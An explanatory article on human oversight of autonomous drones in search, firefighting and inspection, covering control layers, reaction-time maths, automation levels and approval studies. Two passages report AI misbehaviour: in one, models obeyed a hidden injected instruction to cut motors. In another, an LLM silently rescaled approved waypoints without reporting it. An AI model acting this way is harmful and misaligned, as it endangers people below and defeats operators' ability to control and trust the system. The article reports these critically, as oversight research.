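# Human Oversight of Autonomous Drones in Safety-Critical, Unstructured Environments

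## Why drones are used where failure is costly, and what limits control of them

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A person can fly it remotely, its own software can fly it, or the two can share the work. Human oversight means that a person understands what the aircraft is doing, directs it, and stops it before it does harm. This is fairly easy over an empty field but much harder in an unstructured environment, where nobody can fully know the obstacles, people, weather and terrain before the flight. Oversight matters most in safety-critical work, where a mistake can injure or kill someone. Drones now do a good deal of safety-critical work in unstructured environments.

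### A night search in the Snowy Mountains

On the winter evening of 23 June 2026, two hikers missed a rendezvous on the Dead Horse Gap track in Australia's Kosciuszko National Park. Police sent an alpine search team and asked the state fire service for a drone. According to Fire and Rescue NSW (2026), an operator at the command post began an aerial grid search as darkness fell. Software on the drone then detected the pair in the bush, the thermal camera zoomed in to confirm, and the operator switched on a spotlight to guide the ground crew. The trade news site DroneXL (2026) adds that the men were about 500 m off the track and that ground teams took about four hours to reach them. They walked out around midnight with mild exposure. Since the alarm was raised at about 7pm, the drone must have found them within about an hour.

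That gap between one hour and four is the main argument for drones. The aircraft covered ground in minutes that took people on foot hours, detected heat in the dark, and carried no one. Rega, the Swiss air rescue service, uses its drone when poor visibility grounds helicopters. According to About Switzerland's *Eyes in the sky* (2026), the drone scans a set area autonomously at 80–100 m above the terrain and flags possible sightings to a specialist at the helicopter base.

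The Australian software estimated the probability that each object in view was a person and alerted the pilot, who flew closer to confirm whether it was. The inspector in charge gave 35% as an example of a score that would trigger an alert. The threshold was deliberately low because checking a false alarm takes a minute or two of flight, while a person the software misses could die.

One success doesn't establish much. The two men were awake and waving a red phone light at the drone, and DroneXL points out that the rescue doesn't show how the system would do with someone unconscious. In July 2026, helicopters and drones searched for an 83-year-old near the Grand Canyon, but a phone ping led rescuers to him, according to ABC11's *Hiker, 83, found safe after going missing near Grand Canyon National Park* (2026). Good Morning America reported a search in northern California in which dense tree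 canopy kept a helicopter and drones from reaching a lost man, and more than 50 searchers went in over the following two days.

The software can fail even where the camera has a clear view. *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* (Büttner, Führer et al., 2026) describes a search for a hiker in Japan that relied on two image-recognition models with promising laboratory results. In the field, the models classified tree trunks and rocks as people and missed rescue staff who were plainly visible to the human eye. Thermal cameras can also miss people on hot days, when stony ground can be as warm as a body or warmer. In practice, "unstructured" means that the team cannot list beforehand the things that will cause detection errors.

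### Fire, inspection and medicine

*Eyes in the sky*, from NSW National Parks, explains that drones can fly in thick smoke and can also fly at night, when fire helicopters can't fly safely. The US Forest Service's *FY24 FS UAS Report* says the agency's pilots made 17,255 drone flights in fiscal year 2024, 69% more than the year before. They spent about 1,304 hours filming fires, much of it in infrared, and about 855 hours on aerial ignition, in which drones dropped 733,115 small incendiary spheres to burn off fuel under controlled conditions. A drone that lights fires can do serious damage even when it flies without any fault. *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026) reports that Forest Service drone flights on active incidents rose by 2,483% between 2019 and 2025.

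Inspection is more routine. The US Department of the Interior flew 7,993 drone flights in fiscal 2025, according to preliminary figures in the Office of Aviation Services' *FY 2025 DOI Aviation Safety Summary and Annual Report* (2026). That was 29% more than the year before but fewer than the 10,620 flown in 2019. Monitoring and inspection are among the top uses at several of its bureaus, including the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams. The department lost three drones in fiscal 2025, or 3.75 per 10,000 flights, but recorded no drone accidents. The federal definition counts a drone accident only if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if an aircraft with an airworthiness certificate is substantially damaged. A small uncertified drone that crashes and hurts nobody therefore counts as a loss but not an accident.

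The best-known evidence on medical delivery is a 2022 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, in which Nisingizwe and colleagues examined 12,733 orders of blood products that drones delivered in Rwanda between 2017 and 2019. The average delivery took about 50 minutes, 79 minutes less than the estimated drive. Rescuers also use drones for deliveries on a smaller scale. CBS News' *Colorado mountain rescue team used drone to drop flashlight to stranded hiker* describes one on a high peak with a snowstorm moving in.

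Much of this work requires flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the aircraft and relies on its sensors and radio for all information about it. In the United States, a rule that would make such flights routine was still a proposal in August 2026, when Badgi (2026) argued in *Beyond Line of Sight* that it could transform emergency response, inspection and logistics if regulators get the safety design right.

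### Who controls what

It helps to think of control as three layers, each working at its own pace.

The lowest layer of control is the autopilot, the onboard software that keeps the aircraft stable and follows waypoints. A multirotor (a drone held up by several rotors, usually four) will tip over almost at once if nothing corrects it, so the autopilot adjusts the rotor speeds continually. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, the innermost control loop runs about a thousand times a second and the loop that holds position runs about fifty times a second. No person can adjust the rotors this quickly, and no serious proposal for human oversight requires it.

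The planner sits above it and chooses where to go and what to do next. Some of its decisions, such as steering around a branch, take a fraction of a second, while others, such as choosing the next slope to search, can take minutes. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "reactive control", the immediate response to surroundings, from reasoning about the mission. It describes a search-and-rescue system, built at the University of Notre Dame, that reasons about the mission. When a drone's camera picks up a possible clue, such as a backpack, the planner can ignore it, change what that drone is doing, call on the other drones, or refer the decision to a person.

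The system keeps a probability for each of five search strategies (along trails, around shelters, along waterways, following contours, or sweeping a region). When a clue supports one strategy, the system multiplies that strategy's probability by 1 + γ, where γ combines the clue's relevance with the system's confidence in it, and then rescales all five to add up to one. Suppose the five start equal at 20% and a clue scores "high" on every count, which the system converts to γ = 0.8. The supported strategy's probability rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.80), or about 31%, leaving about 69% spread across the other four.

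The relevance scores are a weak point because they come from a large language model. Cleland-Huang and colleagues showed a model a picture of a damaged blue bicycle and asked whether the bicycle mattered in the search for a cyclist on a red one. Two runs of the same question produced opposite answers.

The person is the top layer. Before the flight, the person sets goals and limits: the area to search, the maximum height, the battery level at which the drone must turn back, and the places it may not enter. This planning takes minutes or hours. During the flight, the person can act within seconds at best. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulated wildfire in which certified pilots each supervised four large autonomous aircraft. When an instruction came over the radio, the pilot selected an aircraft on the map, armed it, sent the take-off command and confirmed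 aloud. None of this was flying in the ordinary sense. But the pilots also had to keep their aircraft clear of others entering the airspace, which gave them much less time to act, and they performed worse at this task.

### Battery, sensors, wind and radio

Energy is the constraint behind most of the others. To stay up, a multirotor has to push air downwards the whole time, and in the textbook idealisation the power this takes is

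P = W^1.5 / √(2ρA)

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air and A the total area its rotors sweep. The exponent is what hurts. A payload that makes the drone 20% heavier raises the power needed to hover by about 31%, and thin mountain air raises it further. The Forest Service's totals for 2024 work out at about 16 minutes per flight, training flights included. That isn't a measure of what the batteries could do, but it gives a sense of how short these missions are.

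Weight and power also limit the computing a drone can do on board. A vision–language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, can describe a scene and propose a movement, but the larger ones need hardware that is too heavy and uses too much power for a small drone. A team can put a smaller model on the drone, or send the images to a computer on the ground and depend on the radio link.

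The camera limits what a person or software can react to. Rescue teams typically fly thermal cameras of 640 × 512 pixels. In the benchmark that Büttner and colleagues assembled from real operations and joint exercises with rescue services, a person averages 2% of the image height, or about ten pixels. Flying lower makes the person larger in the frame but brings the drone closer to the trees. Better cameras exist, but the one Büttner and colleagues used for their high-resolution training images takes only one full-resolution picture every ten seconds, and an operator has to trigger it by hand, so they photographed from cable cars, towers and bridges instead of a drone.

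A drone that flies at 15 m/s in still air returns at only 5 m/s against a 10 m/s headwind, so the trip back takes three times as long as it would without wind. A battery reserve that seemed ample on the way out may not be enough for the return.

Satellite positioning is less accurate under trees and beside cliffs, which block or reflect the signals. The error can grow to several metres, more than the gap between two trunks. Some drones also track their position by camera, but that works poorly in smoke or darkness and over fresh snow.

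The radio link also limits control. Even a good link delays the video coming down and the commands going up, typically by tenths of a second in total, and by more over a mobile or satellite network. A ridge can block the link entirely, so operators preset a failsafe response, such as hovering, landing or returning to the launch point. None of these suits every place. For example, a straight line back may pass through a hillside that the outward route avoided.

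Finally, outside software can often send a drone only a narrow set of commands. The Tello, a small drone popular in teaching, accepts short text commands for movements such as "forward", with a distance between 20 and 500 cm. Each of these is a motion primitive, one of a small set of bounded movements from which a planner can build a flight. A person can easily read and check a list of these commands, but they give only coarse control. A planner that has sent "forward 500" may have no good way to steer around a branch that comes into view after two metres. PX4 offers finer control by taking a continuous stream of position or velocity targets from outside software, at least two a second, and it triggers a failsafe if the stream stops.

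### Hovering buys time, at a price

A person can plausibly take part in a multirotor's decisions only because the drone can stop in mid-air and wait for an answer when its planner has low confidence.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't do that. Its lift comes from air flowing over the wing and falls with the square of the airspeed, so below a certain speed the wing stalls and the aircraft drops. The nearest thing it has to waiting is flying in circles, whose radius is v² / (g·tan φ) for speed v, bank angle φ and gravity g. At 15 m/s and a 30° bank that comes to about 40 m, so the aircraft needs a clear disc of air some 80 m across, plus a margin for wind. Over open country this is fine. In a narrow valley there may be no such disc, and a fixed-wing drone that has flown into one needs its next decision before it runs out of room. (Hybrids that take off vertically and cruise on a wing can hover, usually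 at a high cost in energy.)

Even a multirotor can hover only for a limited time. Hovering takes about as much power as slow forward flight, often somewhat more, so on a 25-minute battery a two-minute wait for an answer uses 8% of the flight time. The drone also needs a position fix to stay in place; without one it can keep itself level but will drift with the wind. The place where it hovers must also be safe. A hovering drone would have been a hazard at the Palisades fire in Los Angeles in January 2025, where Avitt describes nine helicopters and a rotation of about ten airtankers sharing the same airspace. An unauthorized consumer drone hit a firefighting aircraft there and left a three-by-six-inch hole in its wing.

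### How far a drone flies before anyone reacts

Suppose an obstacle appears ahead. The drone keeps its speed v for the time t that it takes someone or something to react, and then brakes at a steady rate a. The distance it covers before stopping is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance flown before braking begins, and the second is the braking distance. At v = 10 m/s, a brisk search speed, and a = 5 m/s², braking takes 10 m whoever is in control, and the rest of the stopping distance depends on the delay. Braking this hard requires a multirotor to lean back by about 27°. Solving the formula for v gives the fastest speed at which the drone can stop within 20 m, roughly how far it might see ahead in open woodland.

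| Delay before braking | Distance to stop from 10 m/s | Fastest speed that allows a stop within 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (onboard reaction) | 12 m | 13.2 m/s |
| 2 s | 30 m | 7.3 m/s |
| 5 s | 60 m | 3.7 m/s |

An attentive person might need two seconds to respond, including link delay. Someone who was looking at another screen and has to work out what is going on might need closer to five. A planner that consults a language model can add more seconds. At 10 m/s, a five-second delay means the drone flies 50 m before it begins to slow down, so better brakes would hardly help. Flying more slowly would help, but a drone that searches at a third of the speed covers a third of the ground on the same battery.

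The formula also assumes favorable conditions, with a stationary obstacle, no tailwind and a sensor that sees the obstacle as soon as it comes into range. Sensors often fail to see bare twigs and power lines that early. Other aircraft are also moving obstacles. The pilot in Avitt's account guides airtankers at about 150 miles per hour, or 335 m in five seconds, and stopping would not get a drone out of the way.

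Some decisions can't wait for a person. Onboard systems have to keep the aircraft level, correct for gusts, brake for branches and respond to a lost link. Other decisions can wait if the drone is a multirotor with battery to spare and clear air around it, such as whether a warm shape is a person, whether to go down through a gap in the canopy, whether to drop a package, or whether to abandon one search area for another. Whether a decision can wait depends on how long the aircraft can stay safe without an answer, not on how important the decision is. Unfortunately, some of the decisions with the worst consequences, such as how to avoid a wire across the flight path, leave a person no time. Choosing a landing site when the battery is low falls in between, since it can wait perhaps one minute but certainly not ten.

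### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers have standard names for the ways of dividing these decisions. With a human in the loop, the drone waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, set out a finer scale with ten levels of automation. Operators of undersea robots had much the same problem as drone operators, since they controlled a distant machine over a poor link and could not see the site directly. The wording below follows the later version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, and the last column is only a rough match.

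| Level | What the computer does | Human's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | Direct control |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
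| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Depends on what else the person can see |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Mostly out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

A single automation level for a whole aircraft hides differences between its functions. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They argued that each of these functions can have its own level. In the Australian search, for example, software did most of the analysis, scanning the camera feeds and scoring what it found, while a pilot chose what to do about each alert. Neither "autonomous" nor "manual" would describe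 that drone accurately.

Whether a person oversees a drone's decision depends on speed, sight distance and delay at that moment, as well as on the procedure. Under the response-distance formula, an operator who is nominally on the loop can be out of it for a particular obstacle. For example, an operator may be watching a live feed with a thumb over the stop button, but if the drone is flying at 10 m/s and a branch comes into view at 15 m, they cannot stop the drone in time.

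It also depends on the operator's state. Mica Endsley's 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* gave the usual definition of situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. An operator can do the first without the others, for instance by seeing the battery level without realising that the headwind has put the launch point out of reach. Workload is the mental and physical demand a task places on the operator. The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People use it to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Because such ratings are subjective, the Oregon State team combined its own seven-point ratings with eye tracking, heart-rate variability, pupil size and voice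 intensity.

There are four main views on how designers and regulators should arrange control of a drone. The first is that a person should approve each manoeuvre before the drone makes it. The second is that the drone should act by itself while a person supervises and steps in when something looks wrong. The third, more ambitious, is that one person should be responsible for a whole fleet, setting its goals and handling exceptions. The fourth is that fixed limits should apply to both the person and the planning software, whichever is making the decisions.

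## The case for a person approving each manoeuvre

People who want a person to approve each manoeuvre argue first that if a drone can move only in short, named steps, such as half a metre forward, the operator can picture the result of each one before it happens. If the software also gives a reason for the step, the operator can check it against the camera picture and refuse the step when the two don't fit. The drone hovers while the operator decides, so it covers no distance in that time and the first term of the response-distance formula is zero. A wrong move ends after a metre or so, when the drone stops and waits for approval of the next move. Because a particular person accepted every move, nobody has to work out afterwards whether the person or the software made a decision. This arrangement is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

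Having a person approve each manoeuvre can prevent many crashes if the operator is good at spotting bad moves. Suppose that each proposed move has a 1% chance of causing a crash, independently of the others, and that a flight takes a hundred moves. With nobody checking, the drone has about a 37% chance of finishing without a crash. An operator who catches half of the bad moves raises that to 61%, and one who catches nine in ten raises it to 90%.

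### A drone that asks before it moves

Researchers at the Technical University of Košice in Slovakia built such a system and flew it in their laboratory. *Multimodal AI for UAV* (2025) describes a small consumer drone, the DJI Mini 3 Pro, under the control of an app on an Android phone. A flight goes like this:

1. The operator sets a target on the phone, in increments of half a metre, and the drone sets off.
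2. The phone shrinks each camera image to 256 × 192 pixels and runs MiDaS, a neural network that estimates depth from a single picture. The estimate is only relative: it shows which things are nearer, but not how many metres away they are.
3. When the depth estimate shows an obstacle, the app sends the camera image, a summary of the depth data and the navigation details to GPT-4.1-nano, a vision–language model that runs in the cloud.
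4. The model returns one or two motion primitives, such as "move right 1 m", with a reason in plain language and a confidence figure between 0 and 100%.
5. The app shows all this to the operator, who approves or rejects it. There is also an emergency stop button.

The team used MiDaS because DJI's software kit does not give outside apps full access to the drone's obstacle sensors. They chose a light version because the more accurate ones would have been too slow on a phone.

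The researchers flew each of two courses ten times. In the first, a chair stood in the drone's path, and the target was 1.5 m ahead and 0.5 m to the right. In the second, three chairs blocked the paths ahead, to the right and diagonally between the two, and the target was 2 m ahead, 1.5 m to the right and 0.5 m up. A flight succeeded if the drone reached its target without touching anything or losing its way. The researchers operated the drone themselves, and they knew the system and the room very well.

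| Measure | One chair | Three chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful flights | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mean time of a successful flight | 31.67 s | 76.78 s |
| Instructions the operator approved | 9 of 10 | Not reported |
| Mean time for the model to respond | 2.11 s | Not reported |
| Slowest response | 6.44 s | Not reported |

(The paper's list of individual response times gives a mean of 2.17 seconds and a worst case of 6.41 seconds, which makes no practical difference.) Most responses took 1.4 to 1.7 seconds. The team suggests that the network, the cloud service or a harder-to-interpret picture caused the slow ones.

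On both courses, most failures were collisions. With one chair, the causes were late detection, small position errors, and a mismatch between the coordinates the operator had set and the drone's own. With three chairs, the system misjudged distances or proposed moves that took the drone into the furniture. Ten flights are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since seven successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

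The paper also gives safe speeds of about 0.6 m/s for static obstacles and 0.35 m/s for moving ones. These come from separate tests in which the drone stopped automatically, without human approval. At 0.6 m/s it detected a static obstacle 28 cm away and stopped 10 cm short of it. At 0.35 m/s it detected an object that suddenly appeared 20 cm away and stopped 5 cm short of it.

At 0.6 m/s, a drone covers 28 cm in less than half a second. The model took more than four times as long, on average, to respond, and the operator then had to read the response. So software has to stop the drone before the operator has anything to approve. Even the strictest form of human approval depends on an automatic reflex, and in these trials a slow or inaccurate reflex caused some of the crashes.

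### What the confidence figure and the reasons were worth

The model's confidence figure would be useful if it were lower for bad instructions than for good ones. For each of the ten flights past one chair, the researchers recorded their own confidence that the drone would succeed and compared it with the model's. The correlation was weak (r = 0.14) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). The model's figures stayed between 70% and 90%, while the researchers' ranged from 0 to 100%.

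The more important comparison is between confidence and the outcome of each flight. Assuming the trial numbers in the paper's different tables refer to the same flights, the model's confidence averaged 83% for both the seven successful flights and the three failures. The researchers' confidence was no better a guide, averaging 74% for the successes and 78% for the failures. They were completely sure of one flight that failed and gave no chance to one that reached its target in 28 seconds.

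The researchers judged eight of the ten explanations good, meaning clear, logical and relevant to the scene. One of the other two recommended moving left while rating both the left and the centre as high risk. The second didn't explain why the risk of sending the drone close to an obstacle was acceptable. An attentive operator could catch a contradiction like the first from the text alone, which is a good reason to ask for explanations. An explanation that is coherent but wrong about where the chair is would be harder to catch.

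Fourteen students from the department also rated the explanations, but they did not fly the drone or approve its manoeuvres. They looked at pictures from the drone's camera, with the model's commands and reasons, and rated how confident they were that the drone would avoid the obstacle and how clear and informative the explanation was. The team randomly assigned them to two groups, and only one group saw the model's confidence figure.

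The paper's abstract misreports the result. According to the abstract, users rated explanations as "significantly clearer and more informative" when they could see the confidence figure, but in the body of the paper neither difference is statistically significant. The group that saw the figure rated the explanations slightly higher for clarity (p = 0.45) but slightly lower for informativeness (p = 0.17). The students' confidence in the drone correlated moderately with the model's confidence (r = 0.375), but that wasn't significant either (p = 0.29).

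With fourteen people, only a very large difference was likely to reach statistical significance, so the study doesn't show that confidence figures are useless. The questionnaire was also a poor imitation of an operator's job. The team had removed all distances from the commands, and some students found it hard to judge a move without knowing where the drone was headed. A few ignored the movement and rated only the quality of the writing. Clear writing can make a bad move easier to accept, so such ratings can't establish whether explanations lead to better decisions.

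### Why 90% approval is not 90% safety

The team defines the approval rate as the share of the model's commands that the operator carried out unchanged, and takes a rate of 90% as a sign of "strong operational compatibility" between person and software. But the rate measures only how often the operator agreed with the model, and the drone still failed three times in ten on the same course.

If each flight involved one instruction, at least two of the three failures followed an instruction that a person had approved. The exact number is unclear because the paper does not link the rejected instruction to a particular flight.

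| The rejected instruction belonged to | Successes among the nine approved | Failures preceded by a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| A flight that failed | 7 (78%) | 1 of 3 |
| A flight that succeeded | 6 (67%) | 0 of 3 |

The success rate for all ten flights was 70%. Learning that a person had approved an instruction would therefore have told an observer next to nothing about whether the drone was going to hit the chair. (If the rejected instruction was the one to which the researchers gave no chance, then all three failures followed an approval.)

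Some of these failures may not have been the operator's fault. An operator can approve a sensible "move right 1 m" and the drone can still drift into the chair. This limits what approval can do, because the operator judges a sentence and a picture, and neither shows problems such as a 20 cm position error or a depth estimate with no scale. It also weakens the argument about responsibility, since a log of approvals shows who approved each move but not whether they had the information they needed to reject it.

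The approval rate also does not show whether operators checked the instructions, because an operator who pressed "approve" every time without looking at the screen would have scored 100%. A better test would have mixed known bad instructions in with the good ones and counted how many of each the operator rejected, but the Košice trials did not do this. They also included no flights without an approval step, so they could not show what the operator added.

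The figure of 7 in 10 shouldn't be taken as the best this design can do, because the model was weak. GPT-4.1-nano was the smallest in its family and small even for 2025, and the team chose it because larger versions answered more slowly. Far more capable models now fly drones, at least in simulators and netted cages. A better model would propose fewer bad moves, but it wouldn't fix late obstacle detection or drift, or make the operator any better at recognising the bad moves that remain.

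### Delay, battery and habit

A pause at each obstacle is tolerable when a drone has two metres to cover indoors, but the pauses add up over longer outdoor flights. *WorldFly* (2026) describes a system that flies drones from language instructions without stepwise approval. Its flights consist of up to 100 fixed moves, such as "forward 3 m" or "turn left 30°". If a person had to approve each move, and each took two seconds for the model and five for the person, a 100-move flight would include almost 12 minutes of waiting. Flying a kilometre in a straight line in 3 m moves would take 333 approvals and about 39 minutes of waiting, which is longer than many small drones can stay in the air. In half-metre moves, it would take 2,000 approvals and nearly four hours of waiting.

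Faster models only partly reduce the waiting time. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes TypeFly, a system in which a language model writes commands in a very small drone-specific language. This cut the time to generate a command program to under half a second. At that speed, the kilometre flight would still involve about 30 minutes of waiting, nearly all of it for the person. Larger general-purpose models are slower. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) measured median times of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per model turn in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*.

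This waiting also drains the battery. The successful flights past three chairs took 77 seconds to reach a point about 2.5 m away. At that rate, a drone with a 25-minute battery would end up about 50 m from where it started. The laboratory flights weren't meant to be fast, so this doesn't predict how far a better system would get, but a drone working on a mountainside would need to fly much farther than 50 m.

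The objection about habit is harder to quantify. If one proposed move in a hundred is bad, the operator on that kilometre flight will see about 330 harmless requests and three dangerous ones, and will probably read the 300th request less carefully than the third. Better models would make this worse in one respect, because an operator who almost never sees a bad move gets little practice at spotting one and has little reason to expect it. How quickly attention fades in this task is uncertain, since the Košice flights were short and the operators were testing their own system. The survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) includes "the burden placed on human approval" among the things that benchmarks for language-model drone systems should test.

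### Approving only the steps that matter

One reply to these objections is to require approval only before steps with serious consequences. The search-and-rescue system of Cleland-Huang and colleagues already works somewhat like this, since its planner can refer a decision to a person. A drone might avoid branches by itself but need approval before dropping a package. An operator who gets five requests in a flight can think carefully about each one.

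Commercial practice seems to be moving further in this direction. HeliOps' *firefighting drones move to the next generation* profiles Seneca, a Californian company whose drones fly to fires in teams of five. A dispatcher uploads a waypoint, launches the team from an app and can abort the mission, but the drones find the heat source and spray it with retardant by themselves. Seneca says the drones need to reach a fire within five to ten minutes of its detection and can each fly for about 20 minutes at most. Nobody could approve every move on that schedule, so the main human decision is whether to launch.

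Deciding in advance which steps matter is difficult. If a language model sorts them, its errors determine what the operator sees, and the model in the Notre Dame search system gave opposite answers about the same bicycle. A fixed list is more predictable but will miss cases. The collisions in Košice came from ordinary short moves that nobody would have listed as dangerous.

The request for approval also has to reach a person. Ramos Silva and Burke's software sends a confirmation request before destructive commands such as cutting the motors, but sends it to the language model that issued the command. In tests on simulated aircraft, when they hid an instruction to cut the motors in the input, some models confirmed the command and cut them. They recommend a confirmation button for the operator but have not built one.

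### Approving a plan instead of a move

Another reply is to have a person approve a plan for the whole mission, which the software writes and the drone then flies without further approval. The most direct evidence comes from *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's simulator, one drone mapped a disaster area, another searched it for survivors with an infrared camera, and a third relayed the radio signal. A language model wrote a program to control all three. It gave the operator a short summary, the code and, on request, its reasoning. If the operator rejected the plan and explained why, the model wrote a new plan with the objection as a constraint.

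Ten operators, from novices to experts, each went through ten disaster scenes with each of four methods, for a total of 100 missions per method. A mission failed if any drone hit an obstacle, entered a zone of strong wind or broke certain other limits.

| Method | Missions that succeeded | Mean mission time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the program by hand | 87% | 1,295 s |
| Basic language model, no added knowledge of the task | 11% | 393 s |
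| Full planner, no human review | 62% | 387 s |
| Full planner, with human review | 94% | 463 s |

Review added 76 seconds per mission and prevented most of the failures. It also did better than the operators working alone, in about a third of the time. These results are much better evidence for human approval than a 90% approval rate, because they compare outcomes with and without the reviewer.

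Still, people spotting errors in a plan probably accounts for only part of the gain. Half of the failures without review happened when a drone flew into a wind zone, and the simulator created those zones at random places at least a minute after the start, so no one could have seen them in the original plan. Ji and colleagues give the example of an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the northwest quadrant. That operator is supplying valuable new information rather than checking the software's work. Operators also saw each scene under all four methods, so some may have remembered the layout.

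Ji and colleagues write that confirmation works by "completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution". But 6 missions in 100 still failed, so the experiment doesn't support "completely". It also doesn't show how much effort the review takes, because the reported workload scores conflict. In the results table, the score is 28.3 with review and 42.8 without it, but in the text Ji and colleagues reverse the two numbers and attribute the increase to review.

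The approval-based designs of 2026 also mostly review plans. *As You Wish* (2026) describes a mission planner for precision agriculture with a separate approval stage before execution. *PEACE* (2026) presents a drone planner that produces a complete plan in a single model call. Software outside the planner checks the plan against safety constraints, and a person could review it at the same point. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) keeps the small, bounded step but reverses the roles, so that the person asks for a move and the software determines whether it's safe.

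*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a single sentence into a mission for up to five drones. The operator types an instruction such as "check the houses; one might be on fire", and a language model marks up to 15 waypoints on a map, which the operator sees before the drones leave. It is far more reasonable to ask an operator to check 15 points on a map than to check hundreds of moves. In 255 simulated missions, the drones found the incident 244 times. In five of the 11 failures, the model had put no waypoint near the incident, and an operator who noticed a house without a marker might have prevented some of these. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but its image-checking software missed it, which reviewing the route would not have revealed.

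Sautenkov and colleagues tested no human participants, and they say a user study should first examine error-catching. They also found a problem that affects any approval of plans. In an early version, one language model rescaled the waypoint coordinates just before the drones set off, without reporting it, which shifted every route. An operator could have checked the map, found it correct and approved it, and the drones would still have flown somewhere else. The team replaced the model with fixed code for that step.

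## The case for a person who supervises and steps in

A plan that a person approves before take-off can't cover what the drones find later, which is what matters most in a search. People who prefer supervision to prior approval therefore want drones to handle routine matters on their own, refer hard decisions to a person, and accept correction at any time. The person supervises for most of the flight (on the loop) and makes only a few of the decisions (in the loop).

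Their main argument is that people die while drones wait for an answer. The person a drone has found may move while it hovers. Someone in a river that flows at 1.5 m/s drifts 90 m in the minute an operator might need to notice a request, study the picture and reply, and the drone may then have to find them again.

Jane Cleland-Huang's group at the University of Notre Dame has developed this view in detail. Since 2016 it has been building DroneResponse, software that coordinates several partly autonomous drones for emergency crews. Fire departments have asked for it because minutes or even seconds can decide how a call ends, according to the university's *Fighting for Intelligent Solutions that Save Lives*. In the group's river-rescue design, a drone starts tracking as soon as its vision software detects a person with enough confidence, and it asks the commander for confirmation while it tracks.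 Mistaking a log for a swimmer delays the search by about a minute.

### Finding the decisions that need a person

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) proposes a method for working out which decisions are routine. Engineers work through 17 questions with an emergency crew and record the answers in a shared vocabulary. Each drone has a role, such as searching, tracking or delivering, and a set of permissions that determines which of the role's decisions it may make alone. A person can intervene by supplying information, giving a command or changing a permission.

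One of their examples is a drone that runs low on battery while tracking a swimmer. The table simplifies their questions.

| Question | Answer in the river rescue |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The drones choose a replacement among themselves, unless a person names one |
| What information does the decision need? | The positions of all the drones |
| What limits the drones' autonomy? | Only a drone with permission to act as a replacement can take over |
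| Who may change the outcome? | The human responders, for any reason and during the flight |
| What must the drones do then? | The named drone starts tracking, and the first one stops looking for a replacement |

People can also intervene by giving drones information instead of orders. In a second example, firefighters see smoke at one end of a building that several drones are mapping. They add this to the shared information, and the drones revise their own survey plan.

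Adjustable autonomy lets a person or a rule change, during a mission, how much a drone may do alone. A crew might let a drone track people without confirmation after it has identified several correctly, then withdraw that permission in weather that was missing from the vision software's training data. The crew could also keep the permission but raise the confidence score the drone needs to track someone without confirmation. Failsafes can be adjustable too. In a man-overboard scenario that came out of discussions with the US Navy, a drone that can float switches off its automatic return if it finds a sailor and no other help is nearby, though a person can switch the return back on. When the battery dies, the drone lands on the water and serves as a beacon.

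However, Agrawal and her co-authors cite earlier research in which frequent changes of autonomy level reduced situation awareness, because operators had to keep reassessing how the aircraft would behave.

The 2020 paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes interactions that they had not yet built into working drones. They answered the questions for the building fire themselves, using notes from earlier sessions with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. Their model also does not represent individual people, so it can record that somebody changed a permission but not whether the drone commander or the incident commander had the authority to do so. A crew would have to settle that separately.

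A more basic limit is that questions uncover only the situations that someone in the room can imagine. The group's later work tries to get around this by watching for failures. In *MOMUx*, presented in August 2026, Olesk, Russell Bernal and Cleland-Huang had 12 teams supervise simulated swarms and looked for moments when the teams' awareness or coordination broke down. They found 35 such moments and derived 24 new or clarified requirements from them.

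### From a red hat to a new search plan

The Notre Dame search system described earlier is called CAIRN (Context-Aware Inference for Reasoning and Planning). It dates from 2025 and has ten stages. Suppose a girl with a red hat is missing near a lake, and a drone's camera detects something red in the water.

In the first two stages, vision software detects the object and a vision-language model describes it as a red hat floating in the lake. A language model then rates the hat's relevance to the missing girl (stage 3), works out what it implies for the search (stage 4), and proposes a strategy with a ranked list of tasks, such as searching the shore and then the water (stage 5). The software guides these answers with advice retrieved from 73 entries that the group compiled from search-and-rescue books and papers.

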